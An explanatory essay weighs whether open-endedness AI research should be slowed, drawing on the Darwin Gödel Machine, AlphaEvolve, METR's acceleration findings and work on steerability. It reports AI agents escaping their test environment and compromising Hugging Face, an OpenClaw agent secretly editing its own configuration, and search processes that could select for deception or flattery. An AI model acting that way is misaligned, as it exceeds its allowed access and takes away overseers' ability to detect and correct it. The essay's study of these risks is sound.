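# Should open-endedness research be slowed until alignment catches up?

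## What open-endedness research is, and what slowing it would mean

Open-endedness research is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to build systems that keep producing new things indefinitely. These things, which researchers call artifacts, may be programs, game levels, robot behaviours, mathematical results or other AI agents. In most machine learning, an engineer states an objective, such as labelling images correctly, and an algorithm adjusts a model until it scores well. An open-ended system has no final goal, and its designers hope it will reach results nobody would have known to ask for, as biological evolution did and human science still does.

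Whether to slow this work depends on two unfinished efforts, alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, and interpretability, which tries to find out what happens inside a model and why it acts as it does. If open-ended search makes AI more capable but harder to predict and correct, there is a case for holding the field back until those methods improve. Nobody seems to have published that case in full, but parts of it appear in work by people who mostly want something other than a slowdown, several of whom build open-ended systems for a living.

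### A definition with two conditions

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended from the perspective of an observer if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. Much later work borrows or amends this definition. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind.

The symbols make "novel" and "learnable" precise. A system produces artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on. The observer watches them arrive and keeps a statistical model that predicts the ones still to come. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's loss, meaning how badly the observer predicts artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts. Novelty is then

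$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment $t$. However far ahead artifact $T$ lies, some still later artifact will be harder for that frozen observer to predict. Learnability holds the artifact fixed and lets the observer see more:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

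Every extra stretch of history has to make artifact $T$ easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues use a noisy television to show why neither novelty nor learnability is enough alone. Suppose the set shows uniform random static. The observer learns at first by improving its estimate of the static's distribution, but once the estimate is right, there is nothing left to learn. Individual pixels stay unpredictable, but the expected error is the same for every future frame, so the static doesn't meet the novelty condition. Now suppose someone keeps switching the channel, each time to a new and arbitrary distribution. The observer keeps being surprised, but the old channels carry no information about the next one. A longer history therefore doesn't improve the observer's predictions, and the learnability condition isn't met.

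Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. In another example from Hughes and colleagues, a system keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse finds the designs new but can't learn from them, while a superintelligent alien understands them perfectly and finds nothing new. The system is open-ended only for a human engineering student, who finds the designs new and can learn from them. Hughes and colleagues treat human observers as pre-eminent, so a system stops being open-ended for people once its products are beyond human understanding. This should give critics of the field little reassurance about safety, because the system keeps running even when it no longer meets the definition.

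The novelty condition also requires novelty to continue forever, so no finite run can establish it. Hughes and colleagues therefore add a time horizon. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. AdA's training is open-ended for about a month to a human trying to guess what it will be able to do next, after which novelty starts to level off. AlphaGo, the Go program, also qualifies because people improve by studying its play, and later versions still beat them with moves they did not expect. A language model trained once on a fixed dataset does not qualify, because an observer who has modelled the data eventually stops being surprised.

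The definition would be awkward to use in regulation. It covers a Go program that few people would think of slowing, and it excludes the language models that attract most of the worry, when those models are considered on their own. A rule based on it would also have to specify an observer, a loss function and a time horizon.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of open-endedness. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) argues that no rigorous definition yet exists and proposes that learning is open-ended if an agent must keep acquiring information, at a rate that never falls to zero, to keep improving. Under this definition, unlimited rewards or infinitely many possible actions are not enough. *TerraLingua* (2026) raises a more basic problem. Most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, but open-ended systems produce novelty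 along dimensions that no one can fully anticipate.

### From digital ecosystems to language models

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) traces open-endedness research to artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. In Tierra (1991), self-copying programs live in a shared computer memory with no goal except to survive and replicate. The experimenter starts with one hand-written program, and evolution then produces parasites that exploit other programs and hyperparasites that exploit the parasites.

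Tierra imitated nature fairly closely. With novelty search, published in 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried to extract a principle that would work in any domain. Novelty search drops the objective and favours whatever behaves differently from what came before. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) credits it with showing that progress can emerge this way. The usual explanation is that reaching a hard goal takes intermediate steps that look nothing like the goal, so a search that rewards only visible progress discards them.

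POET, from 2019, applied the idea to simulated agents crossing obstacle courses. It pairs each agent with a course, gradually mutates the courses, and occasionally moves an agent from one course to another. Agents moved this way eventually solved courses that agents trained directly on those courses could not. But Hughes and colleagues point out that POET will plateau once its agents can handle every terrain the course description can express.

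In the same year Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, turned the tradition into a programme for building general AI. An AI-GA is an AI-generating algorithm, one that learns how to produce intelligence instead of leaving engineers to discover the parts and bolt them together. Clune has two main reasons for taking the idea seriously. Hand-designed components keep losing to learned ones, as they did in computer vision after 2012. And the method has worked once already, since Darwinian evolution is a simple algorithm that ended up producing human minds. The programme rests on three pillars:

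1. algorithms that search for neural network architectures;
2. algorithms that learn how to learn;
3. algorithms that generate the environments in which agents train.

Open-endedness enters mainly through the third pillar, which Clune considers the hardest. A generator of environments needs a rule for telling useful challenges from pointless ones. His most promising candidate rewards an environment if agents trained in earlier environments learn it faster than beginners would and still have something to learn from it. These conditions roughly match the two properties, learnability and novelty, that Hughes and colleagues described five years later.

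Clune distinguishes AI-GAs from open-ended algorithms. An AI-GA designed to pass the Turing test could succeed and halt. An algorithm that invents new music forever would be open-ended but would never produce general AI.

Most of what an unguided search turns up is new but dull, and earlier researchers had no good way to specify what people find interesting. Language models have learned some of this from human text. Hughes and colleagues describe how, in an evolutionary loop, language models can both propose variations on existing artifacts and judge which ones deserve further exploration. Voyager, one of their examples, uses a language model to set itself a sequence of tasks in Minecraft, write code to carry them out, check the results and store working skills for reuse. FunSearch evolves programs that encode new mathematical results. In 2024 such systems were still confined to particular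 domains.

Some researchers then applied the search to the agent itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. *Hyperagents* (2026) treats open-endedness and self-improving AI as separate literatures, and presents the Darwin Gödel Machine as a practical case of recursive self-improvement. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) traces this design to the original Gödel Machine, a theoretical system that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting, once it had proved that the change was beneficial. Its modern successors still modify themselves, but they rely on empirical or learned evidence of improvement instead of proof.

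### Three overlapping terms

That is where open-endedness runs into two neighbours, automated AI research and recursive self-improvement. Newspapers and position papers often slide between the three.

Fortune (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean that AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors, so each round of development may go faster than human researchers could manage. Technical papers differ on what the improvement loop includes. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) looks at a single system that helps to modify itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised version for the next round. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole research organisation, in which better AI makes later AI development more productive after some delay, and part of the potential gain may be lost during evaluation, training and deployment.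 *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows the loop to run through people, agents and computing infrastructure together, but cautions that AI doing more of the research does not show that a self-sustaining loop exists.

Automated AI research is the most modest of the three, since it only requires AI systems to carry out research tasks. According to *Beyond Fixed Representations*, current automated research systems work best when the designer has already specified how to represent the problem, how to evaluate results and what counts as success. That is close to the opposite of open-endedness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds a similar split. Most methods with names like "self-refine" and "self-reward" are bounded. They converge, researchers can evaluate them, and industry already uses them. Open-ended recursive self-improvement is still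 limited by computing power, by insufficient grounding in outside evidence, and by models degrading on their own output.

Open-endedness research and recursive self-improvement only partly overlap, in systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Slowing open-endedness research would not affect a laboratory that uses AI agents to speed up ordinary, well-specified engineering on its next model. An endless generator of game levels could likewise continue under a slowdown of recursive self-improvement. A critic who mainly fears AI speeding up its own development should probably aim to slow recursive self-improvement rather than open-endedness research.

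### The argument for slowing, premise by premise

Put together from its scattered parts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Open-ended search adds capability that AI developers would otherwise lack, or would get later.
2. It reduces steerability, meaning how reliably people can predict, direct and correct what a system does and becomes.
3. Order of arrival matters: things go better if good alignment and interpretability methods exist before that capability does.
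4. Funders, laboratories or governments can slow this one line of research without the effort simply moving to other work that raises capability just as much.
5. The cost is acceptable, including the loss of whatever safety knowledge the research itself would have produced.

Therefore open-endedness research should wait until alignment catches up.

The conclusion needs all five. Without the first, there is little to delay. If open-ended search adds capability but is no harder to steer than anything else, there is no reason to single it out. If it doesn't matter whether alignment comes first, the extra time doesn't help. If nobody can slow one line of research by itself, the argument becomes one for slowing AI in general, which is a respectable but different position.

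The first and last premises are also in tension. Hughes and colleagues think that open-ended discovery is essential to any superhuman AI, and that humanity will need such discovery to manage the risks of superhuman AI. The more someone accepts their view of what open-ended discovery can do, the more benefit they should expect to lose from a delay.

### Four policies under one word

"Slowing" can mean several things, and they would affect a laboratory quite differently.

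A ban forbids the work and sets no condition for resuming it. The nearest existing proposal is in the Pro-Human Declaration, a statement by a coalition of experts, former officials and public figures. daily.dev's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen* summarises the declaration as seeking bans on self-replicating or self-improving AI architectures. Such bans would cover self-modifying agents but leave out much of the rest of the field.

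A delay with an exit criterion stops the work until a stated condition is met. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt supports pausing work on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can proceed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would cap the scale of AI training, track chips, and outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence. They concede that new development methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. "Until alignment catches up" is also an exit criterion, but a loose one, because it doesn't specify what alignment researchers would have to show.

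A rate limit lets the work continue but restricts its speed. In the letter that Fortune reported in July 2026, researchers asked for the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to use them. For limits within a single system, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, suggest a complexity budget that stops artifacts from getting complicated faster than people can understand and evaluate them.

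A deployment gate allows research to continue but blocks release until the developer has met some safety standard. It is the mildest of the four and the easiest to reconcile with ordinary product regulation. Its weakness is that a self-improving agent may do its most consequential work inside the laboratory that built it and never be released. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. The agents were being tested at the time, so a gate on public release would not have stopped them.

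### Who stands where

The people who have written most about the dangers of open-ended AI are, on the whole, in favour of building it.

Clune is the clearest case of a researcher who accepts the first two premises but rejects the conclusion. He calls AI-GA research more dangerous than the manual path because the right ingredients might suddenly combine into a runaway process, and the scientist responsible might learn of it only afterwards. He also thinks the resulting AI would be less likely to share human values, particularly if it developed in a ruthlessly competitive world, and would probably be a very large black box. He still asks society to invest substantially more in the research. He argues that the benefits outweigh the risks and that, if this is the fastest path, someone will take it anyway. He thinks even a 1 to 5 per cent chance that it will reach general AI first would justify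 corresponding resources. He wants AI-GA researchers to do safety work themselves and stay in constant contact with safety researchers. He does ask whether some algorithms should be banned, but his concern there is that they would make virtual creatures suffer.

A year later he co-wrote a more tentative paper with Ecoffet and Lehman. They see a basic tension between creativity and control, doubt that anyone yet knows whether it can be resolved, and say they have few confident recommendations. They ask for benchmarks, research on automated interpretability, and experiments on how far a designer can steer an open-ended search, done in low-stakes systems before the problem becomes critical. This is also a view about what should come first, but it would mean building more open-ended systems in the near term, at least small ones.

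Hughes and colleagues make the strongest claim about capability. They call open-endedness essential to superhuman AI in their title, and they expect that scaling up models trained on passive data will not get there by itself. They want safety work to proceed "in tandem" with capability work. They argue that solutions may depend on how a particular open-ended system works, so researchers cannot finish the safety work first and in the abstract. They also write that an open-ended system with unsolved safety problems is not one that people should be striving to build. They plainly intend this as a specification for the finished product, although read strictly it would halt a good deal of research.

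Sheth and colleagues come closest to wanting a delay, and their position has changed. In the 2025 version of their paper, they say that the risks must be addressed for responsible deployment, and they divide AI sharply into open-ended systems and "traditional" ones, which include ordinary language-model agents. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a stronger title, *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. It adds self-evolving agents, which change their own code, memory or tools as they run, and places open-ended systems on a continuum with ordinary ones. Its reference list includes OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two agents with public code repositories. Part of the worry is that passing a safety test today may be little evidence that a system will be safe after it changes.

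The 2026 abstract calls for scrutiny before large-scale deployment. The body of the paper says "before further development", which sounds like a pause, but it also denies that open-ended development should be broadly constrained, and its concrete proposals are audits, oversight and limits on novelty. The most natural reading is that the paper proposes scrutiny as a condition of deployment, along with a research agenda. Both versions accept that putting safety first might slow the field down, and both consider that worthwhile. This is the closest anyone in this literature comes to the fifth premise, but it concerns a slowdown that is a side effect of safety work. A deliberate delay would presumably have much greater downsides.

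Support for the third premise is easier to find, mostly among people talking about AI as a whole. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted by Axios, believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that two Anthropic authors want the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up. Scher and colleagues and Lord Hunt would go further than either, but none of these people singles out open-endedness.

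Almost no one defends the fourth premise, that somebody could slow this line of research while the rest of AI research continues. The Pro-Human Declaration implies something like it for self-improving architectures, but no one appears to have argued for it for open-ended search, or to have defended the full delay.

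## How much capability open-ended search adds

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), on which Clune is a senior author, reports runs of the self-rewriting coding agent with and without open-ended search. Comparing them gives an unusually direct test of the first premise, that open-ended search adds capability.

### One turn of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The run starts from a single, deliberately simple agent made up of a language model, a tool for running shell commands, and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. The language model's weights don't change during the run, but everything else about the agent is Python code that it can edit. Each of the 80 iterations has five steps.

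1. The system picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent produced so far.
2. A second language model reads the log of a task the parent failed, proposes one general improvement, and writes it up like a feature request.
3. The parent carries out that request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children go on to a total of 200.
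5. The child enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

About half the children in the main run kept the ability to edit code.

The open-endedness lies mostly in how the system picks a parent. Suppose agent $i$ solves a fraction $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and already has $n_i$ working children. Its weight in the draw is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

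The first factor is higher for agents with high scores, and the second is higher for agents with few working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. Once it has ten working children, its weight falls to about 0.045, slightly less than that of an untried agent that solves only 20 per cent. So the search keeps returning to mediocre agents in case one of them leads to a better one.

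### What the archive was worth

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Most of the improvements would be familiar to a working programmer. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file, to replace text without rewriting everything around it, and to try again if its patch was empty or changed only the tests.

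These results are from 2025, and SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The improvement is more reliable than the score itself, because the first and last agents ran on the same frozen model and had the same memorised answers available. But a better agent might also be better at getting the model to produce those answers.

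Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The most useful comparison is with the version that always builds on the best agent so far. It still modifies itself, but never goes back to an agent that looks unpromising. The full system beat it by about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot, and those gaps are the closest thing to a direct measurement of what open-ended exploration adds. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, so a search that built only on the best agent would have dropped them.

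The ten-point gain is real but loosely measured. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot to check how much results vary, and found a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On SWE-bench, the runs without self-improvement or without the archive each cost about $10,000, less than half the cost of the full run.

Human engineers had also already built agents that performed about as well as the evolved one. OpenHands, an open-source agent, solved 51.0 per cent of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, and the best commercial systems did better. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent overtook Aider, a popular agent whose developers had been tuning it against that benchmark for a year.

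Evidence on whether the improvements carry over to other models is mixed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that Zhang and colleagues evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5 per cent, against 19.0 per cent for the original agent. But the agent they evolved on Polyglot gained little over a point with either of two Claude models. They read both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, which seems generous for Polyglot.

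Later systems have loosened some of the restrictions. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change how it manages the archive or picks parents. *Hyperagents*, the 2026 successor that goes furthest, makes the procedure for self-modification editable too, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with gains across several domains. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools during a task. The bigger step would be an agent that rewrites its training script and produces a better language model. Zhang and colleagues leave that to future work because of the computing it would require.

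### Reasons to expect a large gain

The strongest claim for open-endedness rests on a conceptual argument rather than benchmark scores. Hughes and colleagues start from the premise that superhuman AI would have to perform a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. People reached their present level by accumulating discoveries, each building on earlier ones, so a system that surpassed them across that range would have to make discoveries of its own. Hughes and colleagues argue that a system is unlikely to gain this ability efficiently from a fixed dataset. The dataset would have to show how ideas develop, including the guesses and failed attempts, which people seldom record. The system would have to learn by proposing ideas, testing them and adjusting to the results, much as scientists do.

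This argument is persuasive about the finished system but less so about the research field. A superhuman AI could make endless discoveries even if no one in open-endedness research had built it. The definition is also broad enough to include AlphaGo, which learned by playing against itself, so ordinary reinforcement learning could satisfy it. Open-endedness may therefore be essential even if the archives, evolving environments and novelty searches that the field specialises in are optional.

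AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, is better evidence that the field's own methods can produce useful results. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and a database of earlier programs supplies material for the next round. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. The system also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, and it sped up code used in training Gemini enough to cut training time by 1 per cent. Gemini models were proposing the program changes, so the system made a small improvement to the training of the models it relies on. Its search method comes from open-endedness research, but its goals were fixed, because people chose the problems and wrote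 the evaluators.

The sudden jump Clune warns about could happen if an AI-generating algorithm needs several ingredients at once, because each might look unimpressive until the last one arrives. Even years of modest results like these would then be weak evidence that open-ended search can't add much more capability.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models a related idea mathematically, although its model covers AI development generally. It uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, to compare the strength of AI's feedback into research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement in the next development cycle. An AI developer can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be fast below 1, so an observer can't infer from a quiet period or a burst of progress whether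 the developer has passed it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect some jumps in capability to stall. If training a model requires two computations that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that one to zero no more than doubles overall efficiency. Progress then stops until something improves the other. The paper calls this a growth spurt. This pattern would fit a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can keep improving the code around a language model but relies on others to improve the model itself. It doesn't rule out Clune's scenario, in which the missing ingredient removes the bottleneck.

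### Where open-ended systems have run out

The novelty of DeepMind's AdA agent began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this plateau to the limited size of its neural network and richness of its task space. Enlarging the network or adding tasks allowed the agent to handle a wider range of environments. The plateau can therefore be raised, but only through continued work, which in AdA's case meant human designers building a richer world.

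FunSearch, a search for mathematical programs, needed about a million iterations to find one heuristic, which shows how inefficient blind variation can be. But that figure is now a weaker argument against open-ended search. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of language-model samples where FunSearch used millions, partly because it benefits from stronger models. Better language models seem to make the search more efficient, so part of what looks like progress in open-ended search is progress in the underlying models.

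Loosely specified research has been harder for AI than optimisation with a clear score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers, with $3,000 of API credit and six days to work. The agents handled all the engineering and produced two papers, but the original papers' authors rejected both. Another run on one of the questions, using a different company's model, gave similar results. "Open-ended" here means that the method and answer were not specified, which is a weaker condition than endless novelty. Two cases are limited evidence, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. But the agents fell short on the kind of judgement a system would need to choose its own direction for long.

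AI agents working alone have struggled to improve on work that people have already heavily optimised, even when they have a clear score to aim for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that human contributors had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and that each further 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and a highly optimised version to start from, but they made only small contributions.

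Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent in this position to a robot that helps pick apples from the low branches, where its contribution depends on how much fruit is left. A similar dependence on easy improvements would explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine improved so quickly from a deliberately crude starting agent and then ended up matching one built by people.

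### Faster AI research, mostly by other means

AI has started to speed up AI research noticeably. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

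The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central inference. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that part of the acceleration shows up only in models Anthropic has not released, which fits the warning in *Recursive Criticality* that self-amplification could begin before outsiders notice.

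Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating with no further growth in human staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. The third term is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, which they estimate at about 6.5. The second is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of many benchmarks. This rise has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

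Cunningham and colleagues base the actual figure on the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 and on a survey in which Anthropic engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain comes to about 9 per cent a point. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. They also think it is rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

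The Indian Express reports that in newer polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model say they are about 12 times as productive, double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By the same arithmetic, a doubling would clear the threshold if the newer model were less than about four and a half index points ahead of Mythos 5. But the polls were informal, and an engineer who works 12 times as fast doesn't make the laboratory's research 12 times as fast, because experiments still have to wait for computers.

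Very little of this speed-up looks like open-ended search, in which a system sets its own direction and accumulates its own discoveries. Human researchers remain in control at Anthropic, and METR attributes much of the gain to their use of models as research assistants. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. The redactions prevent outsiders from measuring how much of the speed-up comes from open-ended search.

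That could change. METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role, and sees no major bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help design the environments in which future models learn. This is close to Clune's third pillar, generating training environments, and open-endedness research may enter mainstream AI development this way without being called open-endedness.

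### Essential, or one route among several

If Hughes and colleagues are right that superhuman AI has to be open-ended, slowing open-endedness research would be a powerful way to slow superhuman AI, because every developer would eventually need that research. If open-ended search is only one of several routes, slowing it might mostly shift talent and computing power to the others.

For the next year or two, the evidence favours the second possibility. Open-ended exploration added about ten points to the Darwin Gödel Machine's score and has produced some useful algorithms for Google. Research assistance under human direction may have doubled the pace of progress at a leading laboratory. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence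 within a year if the speed-up compounds. Even if she is only partly right, a moratorium on novelty search and self-rewriting agents would not have prevented most of that acceleration.

The first premise is much easier to defend if a critic defines open-endedness as broadly as Hughes and colleagues do, so that it covers self-play and any reinforcement learning that keeps producing new and learnable behaviour. But the policy would then apply to much of the ordinary training of frontier models, and the critic would have to argue for slowing frontier AI.

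## Why open-ended systems are harder to steer

An engineer who wants a better image classifier can reward accuracy, which is very nearly the goal, but someone running an open-ended search has nothing so direct to reward. They set up conditions they hope will be fruitful, let the search run, and see what it produces. The second premise of the argument for slowing, that open-ended search makes AI less steerable, starts from this difference.

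### Three levels at which intent can get lost

Ecoffet and colleagues separate three things that people tend to run together when they talk about an AI system's goal.

1. The ideal objective is what the designer really wants, which normally includes not causing harm.
2. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually rewards.
3. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents come to pursue, if the search produces agents that can learn.

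Their example is biological evolution, which they treat, for the sake of argument, as a search whose ideal objective was beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection to intelligence or benefit, but it still produced humans, along with a great many other things. Humans don't pursue reproduction as such, though. They feel hunger and sexual desire because those drives led their ancestors to eat and have children. The environment has since changed, but the drives have stayed the same. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does, and birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

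Explicit and agent incentives can also diverge outside open-ended search. Ecoffet and colleagues adapted their scheme from earlier work on AI safety in general, and a language model trained on human approval can learn to flatter. Open-ended search mainly widens the gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives. The reward in ordinary training is usually a direct, if sometimes bad, translation of the goal, while in open-ended search it is closer to a guess about what sort of pressure will produce creative results. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy or a research funder. If the results are bad, it is much less obvious what to change.

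How serious this is depends on how repeatable such searches are. If small early differences lead to completely different results, the designer can't learn much by adjusting the incentives and trying again, but trial and error might work quite well if different runs tend to end up in similar places. Stephen Jay Gould raised the same question about biology, arguing that evolution, run again, would probably not produce human-level intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues find no straightforward answer in the evidence since then. They suggest testing repeatability in software by running a search for a while, splitting it into copies with different random seeds, and measuring how far the copies drift apart.

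They also doubt that designers should always want to close the gap. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life came from people going beyond evolution's incentive to reproduce. Someone using open-ended search to build general AI might likewise want the agents to outgrow the crude incentives that produced them. The idea is attractive, but evolution is only one example, and it produced the people who judge that it turned out well.

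Clune worries more that a search might reward harmful traits by accident. A researcher might copy the "red in tooth and claw" competition of natural evolution because it seems likely to produce intelligence. The resulting AI might be violent or deceptive because those traits helped it survive in its simulated world, and the researcher might not have realised that the incentives encouraged them. If harsh competition is the faster way to produce intelligence, or if people believe it is, some organisations will have a reason to use it despite the risk.

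That worry applies to some open-ended systems much more than others. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, the agents never fight over anything. Each attempts coding tasks on its own and gets a score. The scoring may still reward unwanted behaviour, but there is no particular reason to expect it to favour violence.

### Certificates that expire

Designers could live with indirect control if they could check the results and rely on the check. In *Position*, the 2026 version of their paper, Sheth and colleagues argue that for open-ended systems a check is only good for a time. Let $M_t$ be what an observer has learned from the first $t$ artifacts, and let $h(A)$ be the harm that artifact $A$ causes. The observer's estimate of the risk from a future artifact is

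$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t],$$

and the artifact is acceptably safe if this is no more than some threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails when

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon.$$

The formula describes a case where one artifact passes and a later one fails. Sheth and colleagues give a parallel formula for alignment, which replaces harm with a measure of how badly an artifact fits human values.

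The formula describes something that could happen to almost any system whose products vary, so it doesn't show that open-ended systems are especially prone to it. Sheth and colleagues concede that the alignment version does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it needs a separate notion of human values. Harm doesn't follow from those two properties alone either. By definition, an open-ended system keeps producing artifacts that are harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, but those artifacts need not be more dangerous.

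A system that produced new mathematical theorems forever would be a good counterexample, because no one could say what it would prove next year, yet nearly all of its output would be harmless. A proof checker could confirm each theorem without anyone having predicted it. Surprise isn't much of a safety problem when a reliable test works on any artifact, however strange. Nobody has such a test for alignment, so the second premise depends partly on how immature alignment research is, and it would weaken as that research improved.

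As written, the formula also covers only dangers that the observer already expects at time $t$, because both risk estimates belong to that observer. An artifact that looks safe at time $t$ but turns out to be dangerous is more worrying. Novelty makes this more likely, because an observer who predicts distant artifacts badly will probably also estimate their harm badly. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust old safety estimates, but it doesn't show that the risk has increased.

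Self-modifying agents make the problem more concrete. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that we should worry about the learner that will produce such an agent's future policies, as well as its current policy. An agent can behave well in every test today and still edit itself into something that people can't correct. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. This is an anecdote from a web post, not a controlled test, but it shows the difficulty, because an inspection on the day of installation would have missed the instructions the agent added later.

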